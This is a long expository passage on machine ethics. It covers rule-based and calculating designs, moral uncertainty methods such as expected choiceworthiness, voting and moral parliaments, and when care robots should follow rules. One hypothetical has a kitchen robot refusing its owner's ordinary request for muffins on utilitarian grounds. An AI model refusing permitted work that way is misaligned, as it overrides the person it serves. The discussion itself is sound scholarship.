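Rule utilitarianism permits all three treatments because the program counts them as cases of one rule, "giving uncertain cures". The rule's total is 20 (−5 + 5 + 20), so the program permits every treatment under it. If the designer had put Alpha under a rule of its own, the program would have forbidden it. Consequentialists often answer the rights objection with rule utilitarianism, but here that answer depends on how the designer sorts acts into rules.

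Berreby and colleagues also ran the case with respect for the right to life as the only good. Under act utilitarianism, the program then chooses Alpha. It scores each treatment by the number of patients whose right to life the treatment does not violate, whether or not they are cured, so Alpha scores 60, Beta 50 and Gamma 40. This version avoids Gamma, but treating none of the 100 patients would score 100, more than any of the treatments. Because the disease is harrowing, a doctor who cared only about violations of rights would be a poor one.

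Like HERA, the program leaves open which principle should take priority. Builders who do rank rules against consequences mostly put rules first, as in six of the seven such systems that Tolmeijer and colleagues list. In *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (2022), a later review of 60 papers, Woodgate and Ajmeri found seven frameworks that applied utilitarianism, three that applied double effect and only one that applied a principle of doing no harm. Builders therefore have little practical experience with some of the constraints that philosophers discuss most.

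### Rules derived from reasons

Hooker and Kim want to base a machine's rules on logic instead of ethicists' intuitions. They begin with the idea that people act for reasons, so an action has the form "if these reasons apply, do this". If the reasons justify the act for one agent, they must justify it for anyone to whom they apply. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, use three tests:

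1. **Generalisation:** the agent can rationally believe that its reasons would still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted in the same way.
2. **Autonomy:** the act does not interfere with other people's ethical plans without their informed consent.
3. **Utility:** the agent can rationally believe that no other act that passes the first two tests has a higher expected total.

Under this approach, the agent first rules out actions that fail an ethical test, then maximises value among the rest. The autonomy test rules out a doctor killing one patient to save five, because murder interferes with nearly everything the patient plans to do. The generalisation test rules out an ambulance using its siren on every trip, because other drivers would soon ignore sirens. Engineers can use machine learning to find out whether drivers would react that way, but Kim and colleagues insist that the principle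 must come from ethical reasoning, because how people behave does not show how they ought to behave.

The generalisation test, "What if everyone did this?", suits machines quite well. The question is hypothetical for one driver, but when a company installs the same program in every ambulance, they all actually follow the same decision procedure.

Whether an action passes the test depends on how one describes the agent's reasons. An ambulance driver who uses the siren because he is late for a meeting with his boss might pass, since few drivers are in that position. Hooker and Kim therefore require the most general description. If the driver would also use the siren when late to collect his children, his real reason is that he needs to be on time. A program has no further reasons behind its written conditions, so a tester has to ask about the programmer's reasons, which fits Hooker and Kim's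 view that the programmer is the agent.

The autonomy test has a more serious weakness, which is that a tiny change in probability can turn a firm constraint into an ordinary calculation. Kim and colleagues consider a pedestrian who runs in front of a car while another car follows closely behind. Braking might cause a crash, but because this is not certain, braking does not count as interfering with the other driver's plans. Failing to brake would certainly injure the pedestrian, so the car must brake. This verdict is sensible, but braking would pass the test even if a fatal crash behind were 99% likely. And if there were one chance in a thousand that the pedestrian would jump clear, driving on would pass too, and the choice would depend on the expected totals.

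Kim and colleagues conclude that the part of an AI system that makes ethical decisions must consist of rules. The machine can then explain a decision by citing the rule behind it. They answer doubts about complexity by noting that an ordinary car contains over 100,000 lines of code. This shows that engineers can manage long programs, but not that they can foresee every situation in which a rule will need an exception.

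### Whether constraints apply to machines

The philosophers Talbot, Jenkins and Purves drew nearly the opposite conclusion in 2017. Constraints limit what moral agents may do, and robots, in their view, are not moral agents. A robot might therefore be free to maximise good results even where a person would be wrong to do so.

One could argue that robots will not always lack agency. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* objects that people who think robots can only follow programmed rules have overlooked machine learning, and cites AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players. But skill at Go is poor evidence that a machine can appreciate a moral reason. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker and Kim, 2019) treats ethics as an internal constraint on autonomy, so a fully autonomous machine would be subject to ethics.

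Even if robots are not agents, their designers are, just as someone who sets a deadly trap can be blamed for it although the trap itself has no duties. Talbot and colleagues therefore need a further argument to show that designers may ignore constraints, and Francis and Karhu report one based on probability. Perhaps it is wrong to kill one person to cure a billion headaches, but permissible to impose a 0.01% chance of death on that person for a 0.01% chance of curing them all. Similarly, if a car has only a 0.01% chance of ever having to choose between respecting rights and producing the best total outcome, its designer might be free to program it to produce the best total outcome.

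Francis and Karhu reply that this works only for a designer who considers one car in isolation. If a company sells 100,000 cars, the chance that none of them ever faces the conflict is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0045%, so the company can be almost certain that its program will violate somebody's rights.

They still think that designers may sometimes program a machine to do what a person must not do. In their main example, a medical robot looks after three unconscious patients with different blood types. Their disease will develop into one of three equally likely stages, each of which spares one patient and kills the other two. A drug would reverse this, killing the patient who would have lived and curing the others. The robot can only give it to all three or to none.

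A doctor who knows the stage would knowingly kill one patient to save two by giving the drug, which most people think is wrong. A designer who programs the robot beforehand does not know who will die, and giving the drug lowers each patient's risk of death from two thirds to one third. Francis and Karhu conclude that the designer may program the robot to give it.

This seems to conflict with the plausible principle that you should reject an option now if you know you would reject it whatever you learned later. Francis and Karhu respond by splitting the drug into three, each affecting only one patient. Giving a patient his own drug is like performing a dangerous operation that halves his risk of dying, and is surely permissible. The same is true of the other two patients, and giving all three drugs has the same effect as giving the original one. A utilitarian doesn't face this puzzle, because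 they would give the drug whether or not they knew who would die.

The philosopher Johann Frick would still object, because he holds that every stage of a procedure must be justifiable to each person at the time, even if a machine carries it out. Francis and Karhu answer that when the robot acts, no human action remains to be justified. But if a nurse learns which patient will die and can stop the robot, she apparently ought to stop it, which defeats the purpose of programming it. Francis and Karhu suggest limiting their claim to machines that nobody can override, or treating the program like a fair lottery whose result people should respect. The first suggestion makes the argument much less useful in practice, because hospitals have good reasons to keep an off switch on every medical robot.

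Francis and Karhu's argument also needs a limit. Everyone's chance of survival might improve if robots killed a few healthy people at random and used their organs to save many others, but most people would find this abhorrent. Francis and Karhu claim only that a benefit to everyone in advance provides some justification, which other considerations may outweigh.

They give another kind of example, in which the program affects how people behave. If police robots responded to any hostage-taking by killing everyone involved, and all potential kidnappers knew this, there might be no kidnappings. Yet a human who gave such an order during a real kidnapping would do wrong. Eggert (2023), in *Autonomised harming*, also discusses the "peculiar possibility" that handing a harmful act to AI could make it permissible. The hostage example relies on kidnappers being rational and on the robots never making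 a mistake, since one false alarm could lead them to kill a family in their home.

### Decisions that machines should not make, and whether rules make them safe

A constraint can also limit which decisions a machine makes. *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)* (Semler, 2025) supposes that machines become competent moral agents but have no conscious experience. Semler thinks we can still have reason to prefer a human decision-maker to an equally competent machine, although we have no reason to prefer one of two equally competent human doctors. Humans have feelings and can themselves be wronged, and Semler thinks this matters for decisions that involve relationships and some forms of responsibility.

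For example, a daughter may have to decide whether her unconscious father should stay on a ventilator. A machine might predict his wishes more accurately, but making the decision herself may be part of what she owes him. A consequentialist could add the value of their relationship to the total. Semler's objection to delegation goes further, because it does not depend on humans making better decisions.

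Designers may also hope that firm rules will make a powerful machine safer than one that maximises. D'Alessandro (2024) argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that the connection between such rules and safety is weak. On this view, a machine can be moral without being safe, or the reverse, and designers should favour safety when the two conflict.

A respectable moral rule could be dangerous. Many deontologists think that causing a harm is worse than failing to provide an equal benefit. Suppose a machine counts harms double and treats every harm in a life it helped to create as one it caused. If a typical life contains benefits worth 50 and harms worth 30, each additional life scores 50 − 60 = −10. The machine would then rank a world with fewer people higher. A rule against killing would not stop the machine from making it harder to have children.

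A rule that the machine must shut down on request would offer more protection, but it would also let a violent man switch off a robot that was shielding his wife.

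## When the machine is unsure which moral theory is right

A designer who has studied the arguments for and against constraints may still not know which side is right, and has to program the machine anyway. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss this kind of doubt in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), and it can remain even when all the facts are known. Their example is Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She may know exactly what the nets would do and still not know how much she owes to distant strangers.

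Their default answer is to apply expected value one level up. The agent gives each moral theory a credence, a number from 0 to 1 for how probable it is that the theory is correct, and the credences add up to 1. Each theory also gives each option a choiceworthiness score, which represents how strong the reasons for choosing it are if that theory is correct. The expected choiceworthiness of an act a is

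EC(a) = Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(a)

Here C(Tᵢ) is the credence in theory Tᵢ, and CWᵢ(a) is the score of act a under that theory. The agent chooses the act with the highest total.

Suppose a machine can kill one person to save five. It has a credence of 0.6 in consequentialism and 0.4 in a theory of rights that forbids the killing. Killing scores +4 under consequentialism, for the net number of lives saved, and −100 under the rights theory. Refraining scores 0 under both.

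EC(kill) = (0.6 × 4) + (0.4 × −100) = −37.6

The machine does not kill, even though it assigns consequentialism the higher probability. But if killing scores only −5 on the rights theory, the total is 2.4 − 2 = +0.4, and the machine kills. The decision changes at −6, and nobody knows how to determine whether the true figure is above or below that.

### Comparing scores between theories

If both scores are on the same scale, −100 means that killing one person is as bad on the rights theory as a hundred deaths are on consequentialism. Few believers in rights have said anything so precise. Most say only that killing is wrong, and perhaps that it is far worse than breaking a promise. Scores of −100 for killing and −1 for breaking a promise fit that view, and so do scores of −5 and −0.05.

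The robot that had to combine Ann's and Bo's ratings faced a similar problem. Comparing theories looks harder, because two people's pains are at least the same kind of thing, whereas lives saved and rights violated may have no common measure.

One response is to rescale the scores so that they have the same spread on every theory. This makes −100 and −5 equivalent, but it can remove all information about the stakes. When there are only two options, every theory that isn't indifferent ends up with the same gap between them, so the machine always follows a theory with a credence above one half. The machine in the example would kill whether the act was murder or a minor discourtesy under the rights theory. To avoid this, the designer has to set each theory's scale over many decisions, so that some choices can count as unimportant.

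### Bogosian's case for uncertain machines

Kyle Bogosian argued in 2017 that designers should make machines uncertain about morality. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023) reports two of his reasons. The first is that moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to cooperate, and can turn a project into an ideological conflict. The second is that when opinion is widely divided, a machine that follows a single theory is unlikely to be following the right one. The paper cites a survey of philosophers in which 32% supported consequentialism, 31% deontology and 37% virtue ethics, which bases morality on good character.

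The argument about cooperation is plausible, although people who disagree about theories may also disagree about credences. The statistical argument is weaker than it looks. The theories agree about most everyday cases, so a machine with the wrong theory may still usually do the right thing. And if the aim were to maximise the chance of acting rightly, the machine should kill in the example above, since killing has a 0.6 chance of being right. A better argument for expected choiceworthiness is that avoiding a serious wrong can be worth giving up the option most likely to be right, which is why Jill prescribed the second-best drug.

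Bogosian's procedure also covers theories that only rank options. As Takeshita and colleagues describe it, the machine goes through four steps:

1. Merge all the theories that share a scale into one, weighted by their credences.
2. For a theory that only ranks the options, score each option by the number of options below it minus the number above it. This is a version of the Borda count, a voting method.
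3. Divide each theory's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are.
4. Multiply by the credences and add.

Suppose the machine can also shout a warning, which would save two of the five people and kill nobody. The rights theory now gives only a ranking, with killing last and the other two options tied.

| | Kill one | Shout | Refrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | 4 | 2 | 0 |
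| Rights theory, from its ranking | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Consequentialism, rescaled | 2.45 | 1.22 | 0 |
| Rights theory, rescaled | −1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| **Total, with credences of 0.6 and 0.4** | 0.90 | **1.02** | 0.28 |

The machine shouts, which is only second best on consequentialism. If shouting were impossible, the same procedure would tell it to kill.

The table measures the spread over the three available options. Bogosian wanted to measure it over a representative set of actions, so that the machine could determine whether a choice was important on a given theory. Takeshita and colleagues used only the available options in their experiment because representative actions are hard to select. That is understandable, but it brings back the problem that arises with two options.

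### Ecoffet and Lehman's learning agents

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, applied these ideas to agents that learn by trial and error and take many small actions in sequence. The simplest method would be to reward the agent with the credence-weighted sum of the theories' scores. But this requires a common scale, and Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that one exists for theories as different as utilitarianism and deontology. They therefore aimed for "proportional say", meaning that a theory's influence should depend on its credence, not on the size of its scores. They tested two voting methods.

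In Nash voting, a separate learning program represents each theory. Each program has the same budget to spend on votes for or against actions, and the agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted vote total. A program that spends heavily on one decision has less left for later ones. The programs train against each other, ideally until none can do better by changing only its own strategy, a situation called a Nash equilibrium.

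Variance voting leaves no room for strategy. The software estimates how well each action would turn out on each theory, then rescales the estimates:

Score(a) = Σᵢ Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(a) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Cᵢ is the agent's credence in theory i. Qᵢ(a) is the total choiceworthiness that theory i assigns to action a and everything expected to follow, given that the agent will keep compromising between theories. μᵢ is the average of Qᵢ over the available actions, and σᵢ is the typical spread of Qᵢ over all the situations the agent meets.

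The test worlds were small grids based on the trolley problem. A trolley moves one square at a time towards X people, and the agent can stand on a switch to divert it. Some versions add other options, such as pushing a large man onto the track or triggering a "doomsday" that harms many people.

| World | Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Divert towards 1 person | −1 | −1 |
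| | Do nothing | −X | 0 |
| Double | Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| | Divert towards 2 people | −2 | −1 |
| | Do nothing | −X | 0 |
| Doomsday | Divert towards 1 person | −1 | −1 |
| | Do nothing | −X | 0 |
| | Trigger doomsday | −300 | −10 |

In the classic trolley world, Nash voting let the theory with the higher credence win, however many people were on the track. Both programs spent their whole voting budgets every time, so their votes did not reflect the stakes. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row, without knowing how many people the second would involve, the programs saved some of their budgets if the first was minor, and the number of people began to affect the decision. Under variance voting, the number mattered even in the classic trolley world, and the agent became more willing to divert the trolley as it grew.

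In the double world, the obvious compromise is to divert the trolley towards two people. Variance voting chose it when the credences were fairly close. Nash voting almost never did, because the program with the higher credence could always force the action it ranked highest. Nash voting did compromise occasionally after the programs had trained without information about which theory they were competing against.

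Variance voting did worse in the doomsday world. Neither theory ever favours doomsday, but adding the option made the agent do nothing in many cases where it would otherwise have diverted the trolley. A simplified calculation shows why, using a single decision with five people on the track and measuring the spread over the available actions. With doomsday included, the utilitarian spread is about 140 and the deontological spread about 4.5. Divided by these spreads, the utilitarian case for diverting the trolley is only 4/140, or 0.03, while the deontological case against it is 1/4.5, or 0.22. The agent will therefore divert the trolley only if its credence in utilitarianism is above about 0.89, compared with 0.5 when doomsday is not an option.

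Nash voting avoided this problem. Designers could also remove any option that is worse than another according to every theory, but Ecoffet and Lehman do not see how to extend that fix to more complicated cases. They attribute such trade-offs to Arrow's theorem, which applies to moral theories as well as voters, and suggest choosing a method to suit the domain. In practice, training with Nash voting was often unstable.

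These experiments are good evidence about how the voting methods behave. They are weaker evidence about whether an uncertain machine would act well, because the researchers wrote the moral scores themselves and the agents only had to trade them off.

### When an unlikely theory takes over

Under plain expected choiceworthiness, an improbable theory can determine the decision by itself. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, imagine a firefighting robot that has time to attend to only one of two rooms. A collapsed person is in the room on the right. Four people live in the room on the left, and there is an even chance that they are still inside.

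Under utilitarianism, going left scores −1 and going right scores −2, matching the expected deaths. Under a deontological theory that requires the robot to save the person it knows to be in danger, going left scores −10,000 and going right scores −1,000. Even with a credence of only 0.01 in deontology, the weighted totals are −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so the robot goes right. It would go left only if its credence in deontology were below about one in 9,000.

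Under expected choiceworthiness, a theory with a tiny credence can decide how a machine ranks its options if the theory's stakes are high enough. Szabo and colleagues call this fanaticism, and they prove that, whatever theories and options the machine has, adding such a theory can decide the ranking at any credence above zero. Gambles on a tiny chance of enormous value have the same structure.

Szabo and colleagues propose two alternatives. One, the highest median, orders the theories by the score they give an option, weights them by credence, and assigns the option the middle score. A theory with a low credence can't dominate the result, but a theory with a credence above one half always determines it. In the opening example, the machine would kill even if the rights theory scored killing at minus a million. They acknowledge that this may be a serious drawback.

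The other alternative, the trimmed mean, ignores the theories with the most extreme scores, up to a chosen share of credence at each end. They think moderate trimming is probably best, but it creates a sharp threshold. Suppose the share is 10% and killing scores −100 on the rights theory. At a credence of 0.10, the theory is ignored and the machine kills. At 0.11, the theory counts in full, so killing scores (0.89 × 4) − (0.11 × 100) = −7.44 and the machine refrains.

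Whether the firefighting robot makes a mistake depends on what its credences mean. Szabo and colleagues base them on how many people in a society support each theory, and they reasonably doubt that the public would trust a robot that ignored the views of 99% of its stakeholders. But if a credence is the probability that a theory is true, a 1% chance of doing something terrible may be a good reason for caution. The example is also only as convincing as the figure of −10,000, which they call a numerical proxy for an obligation's force.

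### Theories without numbers and credences without evidence

Many moral theories don't give options scores. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish theories that measure how much better one option is than another, theories that only rank options, and theories on which some options can't be ranked. The Borda count turns a ranking into numbers by treating every step as equal. In the example with the warning, killing would get −2 under any theory that ranked it last, whether that theory implied that killing was an atrocity or only slightly worse than shouting.

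An absolute prohibition is difficult for the opposite reason. If a designer represents it as minus infinity, any credence in it above zero settles every case in which it applies. To avoid using numbers for this, Kolker and colleagues let designers rank the theories by priority. In their example, stealing insulin is best on a utilitarian theory and waiting is best on an absolute one. If the absolute theory ranks first, the machine waits however much harm that does, so the method is simple to program but builds in fanaticism.

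Someone also has to set the machine's credences in the moral theories. Sepielli (2018), in *Decision making under moral uncertainty*, counts assigning probabilities to moral claims among the most serious worries about the approach. A care robot's designers can check its estimate of stroke risk against medical records, but they have no record of how often a theory of rights has been correct.

Ecoffet and Lehman suggest basing the machine's credences in moral theories on the designer's own beliefs or a survey of the people affected. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021) develops the survey approach with a statistical model that sorts people into a few classes with distinct moral preferences. This measures how common each outlook is, which may be what a public institution needs, but popular moral views have often been wrong. *Accounting for Context* (2026) examines how context should shape the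 credences. This makes sense if a credence measures how much influence people want a theory to have in a particular setting, such as a hospital or traffic, but not if it is the probability that the theory is true, which should be the same in every setting.

Sepielli also discusses a regress in which a designer can be uncertain about how to handle moral uncertainty, then about how to handle that uncertainty, and so on without end. In practice the designer has to pick a rule at some level. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that picking a rule for combining views is itself a moral decision, so putting moral questions to a vote only shifts the problem to the choice of voting rule. The opening example supports their argument, because with the same credences and scores, the machine should refrain under expected choiceworthiness but kill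 under the highest median rule.

### Acting on the likeliest theory, or bargaining

A designer could avoid comparing values across theories by having the machine follow the theory with the highest credence, an approach called My Favourite Theory. The machine then ignores every other theory, even when the favourite has only a slight lead. Gustafsson points out in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that the approach can also recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices on every theory the agent takes seriously.

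A machine that always follows the theory it considers most likely can do worse on every theory than if it had done nothing. Suppose that on Monday a machine has a credence of 0.6 in theory A and 0.4 in theory B, and can take an action worth +1 on A and −10 on B. On Tuesday, its designers reverse the credences after a new survey, and it can take an action worth +1 on B and −10 on A. If the machine follows the more likely theory each day, it acts both times, and the total is −9 on each theory. If it had done nothing on either day, the total would have been 0 on both.

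Gustafsson shows that the same kind of problem affects the Borda count, variance normalisation and other methods that avoid comparing theories. If the scores in the example are on a common scale, expected choiceworthiness avoids the loss, because each act has an expected score of (0.6 × 1) − (0.4 × 10) = −3.4. This is a strong reason to look for a common scale, though it doesn't show that there is one.

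*Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (Rautenbach and Keet, 2020) describes theories in a standard format so that a machine can switch between them instead of weighing them against each other. In one example, an obese owner asks a kitchen robot for another batch of chocolate muffins. The robot bakes them if it follows egoism on the owner's behalf, but refuses if it follows utilitarianism, because of the cost to public healthcare. Switching lets the machine respect different people's views, but it leaves the decision to whoever controls the setting, so an owner can get the muffins by choosing egoism.

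Bargaining is meant to give every theory some influence without a common scale. In a moral parliament, each theory gets imaginary delegates in proportion to the machine's credence in it, and the delegates negotiate over what to do. Suppose the machine that could kill one to save five also distributes a charity's money, and that how it does so matters a great deal under consequentialism but very little under the rights theory. The delegates could agree that the machine will never kill and will spend the money where it does the most good. Both sides may prefer this deal to taking turns or tossing a coin, and they can reach it without working out how many lives a right is worth.

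AI Safety Book's *What is moral uncertainty?* suggests that a parliament could help an AI system adapt better to changing values, favour compromises over fanatical options and reason more transparently. However, the delegates have nothing to trade if they face only a single decision. The outcome also depends on what happens if they fail to agree. If the fallback is a majority vote, consequentialist delegates with 60% of the seats have little reason to concede anything.

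### Language models as judges of the theories

Language models offer a new way to obtain the scores, because a model can assess any action someone can describe. In an early attempt, Takeshita and colleagues trained separate models on data for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, then combined the outputs, giving each theory equal credence. The combination matched 82.3% of commonsense moral judgements in a test set, compared with 71.5% to 77.1% for the separate models.

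This is a real improvement, but combining several imperfect classifiers often improves accuracy, whatever they classify. The utilitarian data also covered only the well-being of the person in each sentence. Three doctoral students in philosophy agreed with the combined model on 14 of 16 pairs of actions, and with Delphi, an earlier model trained on commonsense judgements, on 13. All three thought neither system would help an expert, because neither gave reasons.

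In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) use a language model to retrain an agent that has already learned a task. The model rates the agent's possible actions from five moral perspectives: consequentialism, deontology, virtue, care and social justice. The software combines the ratings into a reward, giving less weight to those that conflict with the rest. It does this with an engineering method for merging readings from several sensors.

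Giving less weight to a source that disagrees with the others makes much more sense for sensors than for moral theories. A thermometer that disagrees with four others is probably broken, but if four moral perspectives favour framing an innocent person and only deontology condemns it, deontology may be right. The method prevents a single extreme theory from taking over, but it also weakens the lone objections that make moral uncertainty worth representing.

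Hughes and Nguyen (2026), in *The Hard Part Is ∆*, propose using expected choiceworthiness to choose between a language model's possible replies. In one case, a model has to give a patient a bad prognosis and can do so bluntly or gently. The system first removes replies that break a hard constraint, then scores the rest on each moral theory, weights the scores by its credence in each theory, and records the calculation for auditors. One provisional option is to rescale each theory's scores to run from 0 to 1 over the permitted replies.

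They add that changing the credences from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3 can reverse the choice between two replies. It cannot under this rescaling, because each theory gives 1 to one reply and 0 to the other, so the theory with the higher credence wins both times. A reversal would require scores that preserve the stakes. Their other advice is better. If a small change in the credences or weights would alter the choice, they say the system should report that the answer is indeterminate, and either offer a few acceptable options or refer the decision to someone else.

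*MET* (2026) gives the language model even more discretion by prompting it to choose a rule for handling moral uncertainty in each situation. The listed rules include committing to the most defensible theory, maximising expected value and choosing the least harmful outcome. The model could pick whichever rule supports the answer it was already likely to give, so a designer who wants consistent behaviour has reason to fix the rule in advance.

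A model can also be uncertain about an answer without having any credences in moral theories. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues, in *Dropouts in Confidence*, observe that language models tend to be overconfident, whereas people show considerable uncertainty about moral dilemmas. When they made models less confident, the models' choices came closer to people's. But a model that is 60% likely to answer "divert the trolley" need not have a credence of 0.6 in consequentialism. It might be unsure what the question means, or be repeating the mixture of opinions in its training data, and the percentage alone is not enough to tell which.

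## When to calculate and when to follow a rule

Representing moral uncertainty requires more computation. A machine that scores every option under five theories instead of one has to find five times as many values and then combine them. Many consequentialists would question whether it should calculate any of these values at the moment of choice, because they think an agent often gets the best results by following simple rules and never working out an expected value.

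### Why consequentialists advise people not to calculate

Critics of act utilitarianism used to object that nobody has the time or knowledge to follow it. In 1971 the philosopher Eugene Bales answered that they had confused a criterion of rightness with a decision procedure. The best investment is by definition the one that will earn the most, but most people do better by buying an index fund than by trying to pick that investment. A consequentialist can judge decision procedures by their results, just as they judge acts, and the procedure with the best results may not mention consequences.

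R. M. Hare developed this idea into a theory with two levels. At the critical level, someone with full information, enough time and no bias would choose the act with the best consequences. At the everyday level, people should follow rules such as keeping promises, because they rarely meet those conditions. Hare wanted people to learn the rules so thoroughly that they would hesitate to break one even when a calculation seemed to favour doing so. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* compares these rules to a plane's instrument landing system, which a pilot in fog should trust even when he feels sure that the runway is somewhere else. The comparison comes from the philosopher Gary Varner, who calls the rules "Intuitive Level System" rules because the initials are the same.

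Peter Railton argued that calculating can also harm close relationships, even when the consequences are clear. In a 1984 article, he describes a husband who explains his devotion to his wife by saying that he knows her needs better than anyone else does and is therefore well placed to help her. She is understandably hurt. Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" acts out of love without calculating, but would change his way of life if he came to think it was not morally defensible.

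Bernard Williams objected that people cannot keep the two levels of thinking apart, because someone who regards his own loyalty as a device for producing good results is no longer quite loyal. This is a difficulty for a person, who has to do both kinds of thinking, but a designer can do the critical thinking and install only the rules in the artificial agent.

### Which reasons apply to machines

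The Andersons argued for Jeremy partly on the grounds that machines avoid human miscalculation and favouritism, and *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* adds that machines do not get too tired to deliberate. If such failings were the only reasons to follow rules, a machine should calculate. *Decision Procedures for Artificial Moral Agents*, a short paper from a 2023 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, argues more generally that the right procedure depends on an agent's capacities, so the right procedure for some machines differs from the right one for humans.

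The question of when to calculate is related to the paradox of hedonism, the observation that people who aim directly at their own happiness tend not to find it. A man who keeps checking whether he is enjoying a party enjoys it less. A care robot that checks whether residents are enjoying a party doesn't reduce any enjoyment of its own, but it may reduce theirs if it keeps asking them.

The point about relationships applies in part to the robot. It has no marriage to damage, but a resident who thinks of it as a friend may be hurt to learn that it sits with her only while her score is the highest on the corridor. The point about bias also applies if the people who supply the values are biased, as can happen with Jeremy.

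Hare's main reason, that people who think they have found an exception are usually wrong, depends on how accurate the calculation is. Suppose breaking a promise would be for the best in one case out of a thousand. A robot's calculation detects 99% of those cases, but it also recommends breaking the promise in 1% of the others. Over 100,000 promises, it correctly recommends 99 breaches and wrongly recommends 999. Even though its calculation is right 99% of the time, the robot should therefore keep every promise, unless a justified breach gains on average over ten times as much as an unjustified one loses. If it wrongly recommended a breach in only one of every 10,000 cases, there would be about 10 bad recommendations to 99 good ones, and following the calculation would look much more attractive. So the workshop paper's conclusion seems right, but it does not justify letting machines calculate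 in general.

### Many copies, and people who need to predict them

Thousands of machines may also run the same program and so share its mistakes, a problem that human agents mostly lack. If each of 10,000 nurses independently has a 1% chance of holding a mistaken belief that will harm one patient, about 100 patients will suffer. If 10,000 robots share a program with a 1% chance of containing the same mistake, the expected number is also 100, but the actual number will be either zero or 10,000.

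Copying a program to 10,000 robots spreads a bad rule just as it spreads a bad calculation. Copying is therefore a reason to prefer a program that people can check before they install it and correct afterwards. A short list of rules is often easier to check because a tester can read it, while a calculator's output depends on the probabilities and values it receives when it runs. This advantage shrinks as the list grows, since nobody could check a hundred thousand rules by reading them.

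Predictability is a stronger reason to follow rules. Suppose a resident has been drinking and wonders whether to tell the robot, which could then adjust her sleeping tablets. The adjustment would be worth 10 to her. If the robot also told her daughter, the resident would lose 15 and the daughter would gain 17.

| What happens | Resident | Daughter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She says nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
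| She tells the robot and it keeps the secret | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| She tells the robot and it tells her daughter | −5 | 17 | 12 |

Once the robot knows the secret, telling the daughter has the highest total, so a robot that calculates will tell her. The resident can foresee this and says nothing, which results in the lowest of the three totals. A robot that always keeps secrets gets 10. Adding the loss of future trust to the calculation doesn't help much, because this resident may have only one secret, and the robot already knows it by the time it calculates. The designer can do better by comparing whole procedures before anyone confides in the robot. Under Bales's distinction, a consequentialist should choose a procedure this way.

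Developers of language models face a similar choice. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. It grants that clear rules make a model more predictable, violations easier to spot, and the model harder for users to manipulate into behaving badly. It holds that rules make most sense when errors would do severe harm, when the model's judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate it. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions for this reason, but otherwise prefers judgement, because rules fail in situations that nobody anticipated.

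Askell and colleagues also worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this isn't in the person's interest, might learn to treat protecting itself as more important than helping. This is a reason to be cautious about training with rules, but it doesn't apply to programmed rules, which affect only the cases they cover. And the judgement that Askell and colleagues favour need not involve calculating expected value, which experienced nurses, for example, seldom do despite having good judgement.

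### Stored rules with a calculator behind them

The philosopher William Bauer has designed a machine based on Hare's two levels. It first looks for a stored rule of the form "given this stimulus, in these conditions, take this action". If its rules do not settle what to do, and it has enough time and information, it runs a utility calculator and takes the action with the best result. It can then store the answer as a new rule.

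HedonMed works in the opposite order. It calculates first and falls back on rules when time is short. Even then it keeps calculating, and the result replaces the rule's answer once it is ready. HedonMed therefore uses rules as stopgaps, unlike Bauer's machine, which builds up precedents.

*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* gives the example of a hospice patient deciding whether to take morphine. Some relatives say it will dull her mind and spoil her last days. Others say those relatives underestimate her pain and that addiction hardly matters now. The arguments confuse her, so she falls back on the rule of taking the medicine her doctor prescribes. HedonMed would also go through the arguments before reaching the rule. Bauer's machine would recommend the morphine immediately if it already had the rule.

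That is faster, and in most hospices it would be right, but the machine might not account for the unusual patient who has to be clear-headed tomorrow to sign her will. HedonMed might account for her, but its answers come late, and nobody can take back an injection when the calculation finishes ten minutes later. A robot that changed course with every new result could also go back and forth between two people, as Winfield's did.

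Bauer's trigger for the calculator is the weakest part of the design. Suppose a care robot has the rule "do not wake residents between ten and six", and its designers made no exception for fires. When smoke fills the corridor, the rule still applies and no other rule conflicts with it, so the calculator stays off and the robot doesn't wake the residents. The robot needs some way to detect when a rule that applies may be wrong.

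In principle it should calculate whenever calculating is worth the delay:

p × G > c

Here p is the probability that calculating would change the robot's choice, G is the average gain when it does, and c is the value lost by taking time to calculate. On an ordinary night p might be one in a thousand, G might be 50 and c might be 0.1. Then pG is 0.05, which is less than c, so the robot should follow the rule. If the smoke alarm sounds, p might rise to 0.5 and G to 1,000. Then pG is 500, so the robot should calculate even if c is 20.

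But the robot can't work out p and G precisely without doing much of the calculation it is trying to avoid. It has to rely on signs it can check quickly, such as an alarm, a scream, or a reading unlike any in its records. Designers can forget signs just as they forget exceptions, but a short list of general signs of danger is much easier to write than a list of every case when it is right to wake someone.

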